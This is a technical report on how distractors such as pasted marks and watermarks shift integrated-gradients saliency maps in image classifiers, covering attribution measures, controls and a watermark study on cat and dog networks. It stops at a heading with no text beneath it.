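# How distractors in an image move integrated-gradients saliency maps away from the classified object

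## How integrated gradients makes a heat map, and what counts as a distractor

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining the output of a trained image classifier. It gives each pixel a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the pixel contributed to the network's score for a class. The attributions can be drawn as a heat map, or saliency map, whose brightest areas mark the pixels that contributed most. People use these maps to check whether a network relies on a sensible part of the picture. One early use of IG was on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist might want to see which spots affected the grade.

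Pasting a small bright mark into the corner of a dog photograph, well away from the dog, can change the IG map even when the network still outputs "dog" with nearly the same score. The dog's face dims in the map and the mark lights up. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced similar maps by laying a translucent watermark over photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark stood out even in maps for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

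The second map could look as it does because the network now recognises dogs by the mark, or because IG divides credit differently among the pixels while the output depends on the dog exactly as before. Nobody can tell which from the map without knowing how IG calculates its values.

### Scores, gradients and saturation

A colour photograph enters the network as a list of brightness values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. A convolutional network scans them with small filters that respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The network then produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Finally, the softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit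 and dividing each result by their sum.

With logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for bird, the probability of "dog" is about 0.94. If a mark lowers the dog logit to 4, the probability falls to about 0.84 but the label is still "dog", so checking only the label would miss the change in the score.

The map also depends on which score IG explains. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG under its present axioms, used the softmax probability of the top class. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also uses the logit. A mark that affects only the cat logit gets zero attribution in a map of the dog logit, but it can get plenty in a map of the dog probability, because raising the cat logit lowers that probability.

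The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Some of the earliest saliency maps plotted these gradients. But a gradient can miss an input's contribution, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, even though its value comes entirely from $x$.

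Real networks saturate as well. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan faded in thirty random photographs from black and recorded the score of each one's top class. For most of them, the score had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause. One photograph shows how saturation affects a gradient map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with probability 0.994, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997.

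The gradients over the background in that picture were evidently not zero. On the saturated stretch, the score hardly changes as the whole picture brightens, but individual pixels can still have steep gradients whose effects largely cancel. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) plotted an example in which the score was almost flat from 30 percent brightness onward while the gradients stayed large. These gradients come up again in "Finding out why the attribution moved".

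### The formula

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from an uninformative picture to the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of input number $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score to be explained, $x$ is the real image and $x_i$ is one of its brightness values. The baseline $x'$ is an image that represents the absence of any object, and for photographs it is usually all black. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes along a straight path from $x'$ to $x$. With a black baseline, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the photograph at 30 percent of its brightness. The fraction is the gradient of the score with respect to $x_i$ at each picture on the path, and the integral averages it over the path. The factor in front is $x_i$ minus its baseline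 value, and it multiplies this average.

For the saturating function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance from baseline to input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the function's full value at that input.

Nobody solves the integral exactly for a deep network. The usual substitute is a sum over $m$ evenly spaced pictures:

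$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the 2017 paper, 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use 200 steps and a black baseline, which they describe as standard practice.

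Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. If the sum of the computed attributions is far from this difference, the computation needs more steps.

Completeness also limits how a pasted mark can change the attributions. The marked and clean photographs share the same black baseline, so their total attributions differ by exactly the difference between their scores. If the mark leaves the score unchanged, any attribution its pixels gain must be offset by an equal loss across the other pixels. But completeness fixes only the total, so the mark's pixels could gain 3 while the dog's lose 3, or nothing could shift at all.

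A pixel gets zero attribution in two cases. The first is when its value equals its baseline value, because the method multiplies the pixel's average gradient by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore stay dark on the map, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out, while a white mark gets the largest possible multiplier. The second is when the score does not depend on the pixel anywhere along the path; *Null importance* (2026) gives a proof. So if a mark has non-zero attribution, the score depended on it somewhere between black and full brightness. That could be at 10 percent brightness, in a dimmed copy rather than the image being classified.

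The straight line and the black baseline are choices. The 2017 paper argued that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that IG is unique under several other sets of conditions. These theorems justify the formula to someone who accepts the conditions, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

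### A linear example by hand

When the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path, and IG reduces to weight times distance from the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

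$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000, so that $C$ is \$115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, and by that measure the second investment matters far more, because an extra dollar there brings in about ten times as much. With a baseline of zero, IG gives $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ to the first investment and $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$ to the second, so by IG's measure the first matters far more. The two attributions add up to 115,000, as completeness requires.

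If the baseline is instead a person who already has \$90,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the attributions for the same model and input become nearly equal, at 10,500 and 10,000.

### From three colour channels to one picture

IG returns three attributions per pixel, one for each colour, but a heat map shows only one value per pixel. IG doesn't specify how to combine the three, and practice varies. Suppose one pixel of a coloured mark has attributions of +0.4 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.1 for blue.

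- The signed sum is 0, and the pixel vanishes from the map.
- The absolute value of that sum, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses, is also 0.
- The sum of the three absolute values is 0.8, and the pixel glows. Sundararajan and colleagues combined channels this way in 2016. Clark and colleagues average the absolute values instead, which gives the same picture up to scale.

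*Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a test on synthetic images, raised this cancellation as a practical concern about its own procedure of summing heat maps over channels. Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the sign. That is a serious loss for studying distractors, because a mark that lowers the "dog" score can look identical to one that raises it.

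Scaling also affects the heat map. Many maps cap the attributions at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest too faint to see. In a 224 by 224 image, the top one percent is about 500 pixels, so a mark 20 pixels square, which has 400, can be entirely above the cap. The map then does not show how far above the cap the mark's attributions are. Some of the maps in the 2017 paper multiply the original photograph by the attributions, which favours areas that were already bright.

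### Three questions about a region

"Where the network looks" can mean at least three things. The first is sensitivity, or how much the score would change if these pixels changed slightly, which is given by the gradient at the image. The second is the removal effect, or how much the score changes when a region is removed and the rest of the picture stays, which can only be found by running the network again. The third, and the only one IG computes, is how much each pixel contributes to the difference between this image's score and the baseline's.

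Ancona and colleagues prove that removal and IG agree for linear models when the baseline is zero. They also prove that no method of the kind they study can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. Three small functions show how much the results can differ. Each cell gives the value for $x_1$, then for $x_2$, with a baseline of zero.

| Score and input | Gradient at the input | Fall in score if that input is set to 0 | IG attribution |
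|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ at (100,000, 1,000) | 1.05, 10 | 105,000, 10,000 | 105,000, 10,000 |
| $\min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The middle row is the most relevant to pasted marks, with $x_1$ as the dog and $x_2$ as the mark. Either alone brings the score to its maximum, so removing the mark doesn't change the score. IG still gives the mark half the credit, because both inputs brighten together along the straight path while the score rises. In the bottom row, a function from the 2017 paper, $x_2$ gets no credit even though the score drops to zero without it.

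No image on the path from black to the marked photograph shows the dog without the mark, so IG never runs the network on the image that would show how removing the mark changes the score. In a distractor test, the experimenter already has that image, which is the photograph before anything was pasted in. To remove a region that was in the scene from the start, the experimenter has to fill the hole with something, and the filling can itself affect the score.

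Sarpong and Commey warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, and they argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions about things such as references and paths. A map is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on, whether or not it looks right to a person. Ancona and colleagues note that people prefer maps that match their expectations, even over maps that reflect the network better. A map that highlights a mark in the corner of the image looks wrong to almost everyone, but it may still be faithful.

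### What "distractor" means

In this report, a distractor is any region of an image, added or already present, that is not part of the object being classified, such as a sticker in the corner or the leaf under a butterfly. Such a region counts whether or not it affects the score. The leaf may well raise the butterfly's score, because some butterflies sit on particular plants and a network can learn that association.

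In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) define a narrower term, "contextual distractor", as a region that lowers the target class's score when added to the rest of the image, even if the predicted label stays the same. They trained a network to tell dogs, cats and birds apart, with a red marker on every dog picture and on 30 percent of the cat pictures. In cat pictures, the marker raised the cat logit when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. The definition depends only on the region's effect in the complete image, so its effect in partial images does not count.

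Some papers use "distractor" in a different sense. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use it for the component of the data that carries no information about the desired output and that a good model has to cancel. In their example, the first of two input numbers contains the signal plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. This report calls an input like the second one a suppressor, a term that *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces to statistical work from 1941. A suppressor carries no information about the class by itself, but the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

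With a signal of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, the inputs are 0.6 and 0.1 and the score is 0.5. IG with a zero baseline gives 0.6 to the first input and −0.1 to the second. The −0.1 correctly describes the model, which depends on the second input: setting that input to zero raises the score to 0.6, which is 0.1 too high. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020), which includes a test built on the same construction, counts credit to the noise input as a failure of IG because that input carries no information about the target. This criticism is fair if the map is supposed to show which inputs are informative about the class, which depends on the data as much as on the network.

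A single mark can be both a distractor and a suppressor. Clark and colleagues describe a watermark that overlaps the animal, where a good network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the fur beneath. But a method that filters out the kind of noise Kindermans describes may still fail a test with a sticker in the corner of the image.

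## Inserting a distractor and measuring the shift

A distractor test compares the IG maps of two photographs that are identical except for one added region. If the network gives both the same class and nearly the same score, the experimenter can measure how much attribution the added region received and whether the object lost any. Several steps in this procedure can produce a large apparent shift on their own.

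### Preparing the two photographs

The test starts with photographs that the network classifies correctly and by a clear margin, with the logit of the correct class well above the next highest. If the logits were 5.0 for dog and 4.9 for cat, almost any added mark could flip the label, and then the map ought to change. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses only correctly classified images, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. Selecting images this way limits the results to images that are easy for the network to classify.

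The simplest distractor is a solid square. It is easy to reproduce, and its outline gives an exact mask (the list of pixels in the square). But pasting it into the image also removes the patch of background underneath.

Clark and colleagues use a translucent watermark that turns a pixel of brightness $x$, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, into $1 - w(1 - x)$, with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4 inside the logo and lettering. This raises a black pixel to between 0.6 and 0.8 and leaves a white pixel unchanged, so the watermark stands out on a dark coat and almost disappears on snow.

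The third option is to paste in an object. Yang and Kim cut out objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks, scale them to between a third and a half of the scene, and paste them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This suits a network that classifies scenes, but if the network classifies objects, a pasted dog is evidence for "dog" and the score will probably change.

The mark's colour should differ from the baseline's, since a black sticker gets no attribution against a black baseline and would pass any test that uses one. It also helps to display the baseline as a picture before relying on it, because many networks take pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, which makes an array of zeros mid-grey. *Greedy PIG* (2023), which compares attribution methods on the network MobileNetV2, has a grey baseline, so a grey sticker would get no attribution there even though a black one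 could get a lot.

The mark should be clear of the object so that it doesn't cover any of the evidence for the class. Adding it after the photograph has been resized to the network's input size avoids the blurring of its edge into neighbouring pixels that resizing would cause. Subtracting the unmarked image from the marked one should then give exactly zero everywhere outside the mask.

### Confirming the score and computing the maps

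The next step is to run the network on both photographs and compare the logits, because probabilities can hide a large change. If the dog logit falls from 12 to 9 while two rival classes stay at 0, the probability of "dog" remains above 0.999. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, keep a pair of images only if the top class is the same for both, and mention a limit on the change in confidence as a stricter option. The stricter option suits a distractor test better, because any change in the score must also appear in the attributions. Experimenters should choose the limit, say 2 percent of the clean logit, before looking at any maps.

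If an ordinary mark moves the score too far, the experimenter can adjust its pixels until it doesn't. Yang and Kim start from the pixels of a dog and change them step by step to minimise

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 \;-\; \eta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{R}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of logits for the clean image and $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes to the pixels. The first term is the distance between the logit vectors for the clean and patched images. The second term, weighted by a small number $\eta$, rewards a large change so that the patch doesn't fade away. $\mathcal{R}$ penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the patch. In one example, the distance between the two vectors was 0.2, compared with a length of 31.9 for the clean vector, and the patch still looked like a dog.

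Yang and Kim may overstate the case when they describe such a patch as having no function. The procedure can succeed either by finding pixels the network ignores or by balancing pixels that raise a logit against others that lower it, and IG produces very different attributions in the two cases.

Both IG runs need the same class, score type, baseline, number of steps and preprocessing. They should also save the signed attributions for all three colour channels before any capping, scaling or drawing.

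The mask has to match the network's input size too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of questions about computer-drawn scenes, used images of 320 by 480 pixels, but the network took 128 by 128, so the masks had to be shrunk along with the images. If the map has one value per patch instead of per pixel, some patches will straddle the distractor's edge. Nagarajan and colleagues weight each patch's attribution by the fraction of the patch that the mask covers.

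### An example with four inputs

Suppose an image has four pixels. Two belong to the object, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two to the distractor, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The score is

$$F = 0.4a_1 + 0.4a_2 + 0.5d_1 - 0.5d_2$$

In the clean image the object pixels are 1 and the distractor pixels are 0, so the score is 0.8. Inserting the distractor sets $d_1$ and $d_2$ to 1. Their effects cancel, so the score stays at 0.8.

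The model is linear and the baseline is black, so each attribution is the weight times the pixel value. With the distractor present, the attributions are 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.5. The object's pixels have the same attributions as before, but most of the usual measures show a large change.

| Measure | Clean image | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Signed sum over the object | 0.8 | 0.8 |
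| Signed sum over the distractor | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor share, from absolute values | 0% | 56% |
| Distractor share, from positive values only | 0% | 38% |
| Object share, from absolute values | 100% | 44% |
| Object's brightness on a map scaled to its own maximum | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The distractor's absolute attribution is 1.0 out of a total of 1.8, or 56 percent. Setting $d_1$ alone to zero would lower the score to 0.3, so the model does depend on that pixel, and IG correctly reflects this. But the distractor as a whole contributes nothing to the score, and a reader who sees more than half the map's brightness on it will probably conclude that it does.

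### What each measure can miss

The distractor share is the fraction of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the distractor. With $a_i$ now standing for the attribution of input $i$, and $D$ for the set of inputs in the distractor,

$$\text{share}(D) = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

The share is easy to compute and matches what a person sees in the usual heat map. It misses cancellation, as the example shows, and it depends on how the experimenter combines the colour channels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tries ten ways of combining them and reports the best for each attribution method. For its version of the share, squaring the channel values worked best. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest pixels, so in the four-input example it would raise the distractor's share from 56 to 61 percent. Shares from two papers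 are comparable only if both papers combined the channels in the same way.

A large mark receives more attribution than a small one just because it has more pixels, so it helps to divide the mark's share of the attribution by the fraction of the image it covers. A 28 by 28 pixel square covers about 1.56 percent of a 224 by 224 image. If its share is 6.25 percent, its pixels have on average four times the attribution of a typical pixel in the image. Clark and colleagues use this ratio for a watermark that covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, about 12 percent, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a share of about 24 percent.

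The ratio's maximum depends on the distractor's size. Because the share can't exceed 100 percent, the ratio can't exceed about 8 for that watermark or 64 for the small square. A small mark can have a very high ratio and a negligible share, so it makes sense to report both.

The signed regional sum adds up the attributions in the distractor, keeping their signs. It is the region's net contribution to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Nagarajan and colleagues use such a sum for the attribution methods they compare. Unlike the share, the sum cannot distinguish a mark that has no effect on the network's score from one whose strong opposing effects cancel out. It also differs from the removal effect, except in special cases such as this linear model.

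Other measures compare rankings. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take the 100 largest attributions in each map and divide the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the lists share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. In a 224 by 224 colour image, 100 attributions are the top 0.07 percent. The small square alone has 2,352, enough to fill the list. In the four-input example, the top two by absolute value are $a_1$ and $a_2$ before the insertion and $d_1$ and $d_2$ after it, so the overlap is zero even though neither object pixel has lost any attribution.

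In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) blur each saliency map and keep only as many top pixels as the relevant object has. They point out that this can discard substantial attribution on other objects that falls just below the cutoff.

The last common measure is the share of attribution that falls inside the object's mask. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted its use as a test of attribution methods, because the surroundings can be real evidence, like the leaf under the butterfly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* addresses this by placing objects on a uniform floor that carries no information about the answer. The problem is smaller in a distractor test, which measures how much the object's share changes from its starting value. But the share alone doesn't show where the rest of the attribution went, and it can fall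 even when the amount of attribution on the object hasn't.

That weakness affects how to read a result from Kim and colleagues. They trained networks on small black images containing a white letter and up to two white boxes, and checked on every combination that the label depended only on the intended objects. For every attribution method tested, including IG, the share of attribution on the relevant object was lower when an irrelevant object was present. Kim and colleagues conclude that attribution moved from the relevant object to the irrelevant one. It may have, but the share would also fall if the relevant object kept all its attribution and the irrelevant one added to the total. Comparing signed sums before and after the irrelevant object was added would distinguish the two explanations.

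### What completeness requires

Let $A_D$ be the sum of the signed attributions over the distractor's region and $A_R$ the sum over the rest of the image. Subtracting the completeness equation for the clean photograph $x$ from the one for the marked photograph $\tilde{x}$ cancels the baseline's score and leaves

$$\Delta A_D + \Delta A_R = F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)$$

If the score hasn't changed, $\Delta A_R = -\Delta A_D$, so the rest of the image loses what the distractor's region gains.

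In practice, adding the distractor changes the score slightly. Suppose the dog logit is 8.0 for the clean photograph, 7.7 for the marked one and 0.5 for the baseline. The attributions then total 7.5 and 7.2. If the region's sum rises from 0.2 to 1.4, the rest must fall from 7.3 to 5.8. The region's gain accounts for 1.2 of that 1.5 drop, and the lower score accounts for the other 0.3.

The equation doesn't show which pixels lost attribution. If the dog's sum fell from 5.0 to 4.8 and the background's from 2.3 to 1.0, the loss was mostly in the background, and it would be wrong to report that the mark drew attribution away from the dog. Locating the loss requires a mask for the object as well as one for the distractor.

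None of this holds for absolute values. In the four-input example, the signed total is 0.8 in both images, but the absolute total rises from 0.8 to 1.8 because the distractor adds absolute attribution without reducing that of any other pixel.

Scaling each map so that its own largest absolute value is white also distorts the comparison, because the same brightness then represents different attributions in the two maps. In the example, the largest absolute attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the object fades to 80 percent of its earlier brightness even though its attributions haven't changed.

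Yang and Kim drop negative attributions because they are looking for regions that a map wrongly marks as important. They then cap the rest at the 99th percentile and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. They compare the average attribution in the patch's region with and without the patch, and count a change of more than 10 percent as a failure, a threshold they set by eye. This is a reasonable test of whether a viewer would notice the patch in the map, but it can't show that attribution moved there from elsewhere. Because the threshold is relative, a corner with low attribution fails even if its average only rises from 0.010 to 0.012.

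For display, the remedy is to draw both maps on one common scale and add a third map of the signed differences.

### Controls

A high distractor share means little until there is something to compare it with. These comparisons cover the main alternatives:

- Measure the same region in the clean photograph. A corner with a fence post in it may have had a high share already, and only the change belongs to the mark.
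- Move the mark to other places in the same photograph. Clark and colleagues ran their experiment with the watermark in a fixed position and again with random positions. Regions without a mark are useful too: Nagarajan and colleagues compare their distractors with 200 randomly chosen image regions for each network.
- Repeat the test at several contrasts. With a black baseline, halving the brightness of a white mark halves the factor by which IG multiplies the average gradient. If the mark's attribution also halves, the gradients have stayed about the same and the brightness explains the change. Clark and colleagues tested a single watermark design and left a graded test of this kind to future work.
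- Compute the same share for a map that involves no network. The Laplace filter, an edge detector that Clark and colleagues use, adds a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, which gives zero in flat areas and large values at edges.
- Replace the trained weights with random numbers and compute IG again. Yang and Kim cite work by Adebayo and colleagues from 2018, in which some attribution methods gave visually identical maps after this change. If the distractor's share is as high in the random network as in the trained one, it is not evidence of anything the network learned.
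- Increase the number of integration steps until completeness holds closely enough for the comparison.

An edge filter is a weak control for a solid square because it responds only along the outline. Clark and colleagues also treat the photograph itself as an attribution map. With a black baseline, the photograph's pixel values are the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula, so the raw image is the map IG would produce, up to scale, if the average gradient were the same everywhere. If a white 28 by 28 square is placed on a photograph whose other pixels have an average brightness of 0.4, the square has 3.8 percent of the total brightness, or 2.4 times its share of the area. An IG ratio of 2.4 could therefore arise without any special response to the square, but a ratio of 10 would require larger average gradients on the square than elsewhere.

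The last control needs a tighter standard than a single map does. In the example with a total of 7.5, the 5 percent error that Sundararajan and colleagues accept is 0.375, which is more than the 0.3 by which the score fell. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* requires an error below 1 percent. It tries 300 steps for each image, then 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000, and discards any image whose error is still too high. Anyone who does the same should report how many images they discarded, since those with the most erratic gradients are the most likely to be excluded.

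The completeness error can be small even when parts of the map are inaccurate, because it measures only the total, where errors can cancel. Doubling the number of steps and recomputing the distractor's signed sum is a more direct check. If the sum changes by about as much as the shift under study, the computation needs more steps.

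## Watermarks on cat and dog photographs

Clark and colleagues trained their own networks, because experimenters who run a distractor test on someone else's network seldom know what it learned about marks like the one in the test. They trained some networks on photographs in which a watermark helped predict the correct label, some on photographs in which the watermark was present but didn't help, and the rest on photographs without it. If an IG map shows what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out far more in the maps for networks that learned to use it.

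### The horse photographs

The study re-examines a well-known success of saliency maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs by working backward layer by layer. In some horse photographs, the map for one classifier was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

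Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the classifier failed to recognise the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. This problem was not apparent from its average precision on horses, which was 80 percent, against 82 percent for the other classifier.

The model that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises local patterns with fixed statistics and passes the result to a linear model. The other classifier was a convolutional network, and removing the tag changed neither its answer nor its map. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different convolutional network trained on Pascal VOC, for which an LRP map did highlight the watermark. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network used the watermark.

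Clark and colleagues doubt that inference. A bright watermark is evidence of reliance only if the watermark would be dim in a network that doesn't rely on it. The 2019 paper contains one comparison with such a network, a convolutional network that ignored the tag and whose map didn't highlight it. But the two classifiers differed in design and in the version of LRP applied to them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reliance. These doubts don't affect the editing experiment, which tested the classifier's answers directly.

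### Three training sets

Clark and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, all 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection:

- In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats have the watermark, so its presence suggests "dog" and its absence suggests "cat".
- In the balanced version, half of each class has it, so it says nothing about the class.
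- In the no-watermark version, no picture has it.

They randomly split each version five times into 6,720 pictures for training, 1,440 for choosing the best stage of training and 1,440 for testing. For each split they trained five networks from different random starting weights, making 25 networks per version and 75 in all. Each was a small convolutional network with three convolutional layers, built only to tell cats from dogs.

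Every network classified each test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without. Clark and colleagues computed IG maps for both copies using a standard software library's default settings, which include a baseline of zeros. They took absolute values and calculated the watermark's relative importance, which is its share of the attribution divided by its share of the area.

They considered four possible reasons for a high value, each with its own prediction.

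| Possible reason | Predicted relative importance |
|---|---|
| The mark is informative about the class | Much higher in confounded networks than in the others |
| The mark is a suppressor, which the network uses to clean up the pixels it overlaps | Much higher in balanced networks than in no-watermark networks, and perhaps slightly below the confounded ones |
| The mark is new to the network | High only in no-watermark networks, and only when the mark is present |
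| The mark is visually salient | High in all networks when the mark is present, with little difference between them |

They also allowed for a mixture of these reasons, or something else. When the watermark is always in the same place, an empty space there is a clue to "cat". Under the informativeness hypothesis, a confounded network should therefore give that area similar importance whether or not the mark is present.

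### Accuracy with and without the clue

The test would mean little if the confounded networks had ignored the watermark, so Clark and colleagues checked whether the networks used it by measuring the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

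| Training version | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks scored 0.92 where the watermark was a reliable clue and 0.79 where it was not, so they had clearly learned to use it. Their score of 0.86 on pictures without a watermark shows that they had also learned something about the animals. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three test sets.

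### What the IG maps showed

Relative importance was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the watermark was present, and around 1 when it was absent. These are the averages for IG and for two maps that involve no network.

| Source of the map | Cats, marked | Dogs, marked | Cats, unmarked | Dogs, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded networks | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Balanced networks | 1.72 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
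| No-watermark networks | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| The photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The watermark received about 20 percent of the absolute attribution in the balanced networks, 22 percent in the confounded ones and 29 percent in those trained without it. Most of the attribution was elsewhere in the image, but a watermark with twice the average importance is easy to see in a saliency map.

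The ordering fits the informativeness hypothesis poorly. The watermark had only slightly more importance in networks that had learned to use it than in the balanced networks, for which it was useless, and less than in the no-watermark networks, which had not been exposed to it before. The ordering doesn't fit the suppressor hypothesis any better, because the balanced networks had the lowest values. Novelty may explain why the no-watermark networks had the highest values, but it can't explain why the others were well above 1.

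Clark and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in relative importance each factor explained. For IG, the presence of the watermark explained 64 percent across all three kinds of network, and the training version explained 11 percent. When they compared only confounded and balanced networks, the training version explained just 2 percent. This comparison matters most to someone looking for shortcuts, because both kinds of network were trained on watermarked images, but only the confounded networks could use the watermark to tell the classes apart.

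The result held for all five attribution methods in the study, not just IG. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variance, while the confounded–balanced difference never explained more than 3 percent. Putting the watermark in random positions gave similar results.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a mark. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles using the hue, lightness and saturation of each pixel. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The networks came to rely heavily on lightness, and their AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures. Yet IG gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever version the network had been trained on.

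### Reversing the colour code

A light watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges, and either could attract attribution. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness code, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest, and repeated the experiment with new networks trained on the recoded pictures. Reversing the code changes neither how the pictures look to a person nor the absolute output of the edge filter.

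The networks learned the task just as well, and the confounded ones relied on the watermark about as much as before, with AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced pictures. But the IG maps changed:

| Training version | Effect of adding the watermark, usual code | Effect of adding the watermark, reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Relative importance rises | Relative importance falls |
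| Balanced | Relative importance rises | Relative importance falls |
| No watermark | Relative importance rises | No visible change |

Adding the watermark would therefore make its area less prominent in the IG map of a confounded network with reversed coding, even though the network depended on the watermark. This is probably the study's most worrying result for judging whether a network has learned a shortcut.

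Clark and colleagues conclude that the size of the pixel values matters more than edges. For IG, reversing the code also changed the baseline of zeros from black to white. This put the light watermark close to the baseline, which reduced the factor by which IG multiplies the watermark's gradients. The word "salience" in the paper's title can be misleading. The watermark was equally conspicuous to the eye under both codes, so visual prominence can't explain why its attribution rose under one and fell under the other.

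The result for the no-watermark networks also complicates the conclusion, because relative importance should have fallen in those networks too if pixel values alone determined the map. Presumably their gradients on the unfamiliar mark were large enough to make up for the smaller multiplier. The paper's discussion omits this exception and groups IG with the methods whose response reversed.

### How much the network still mattered

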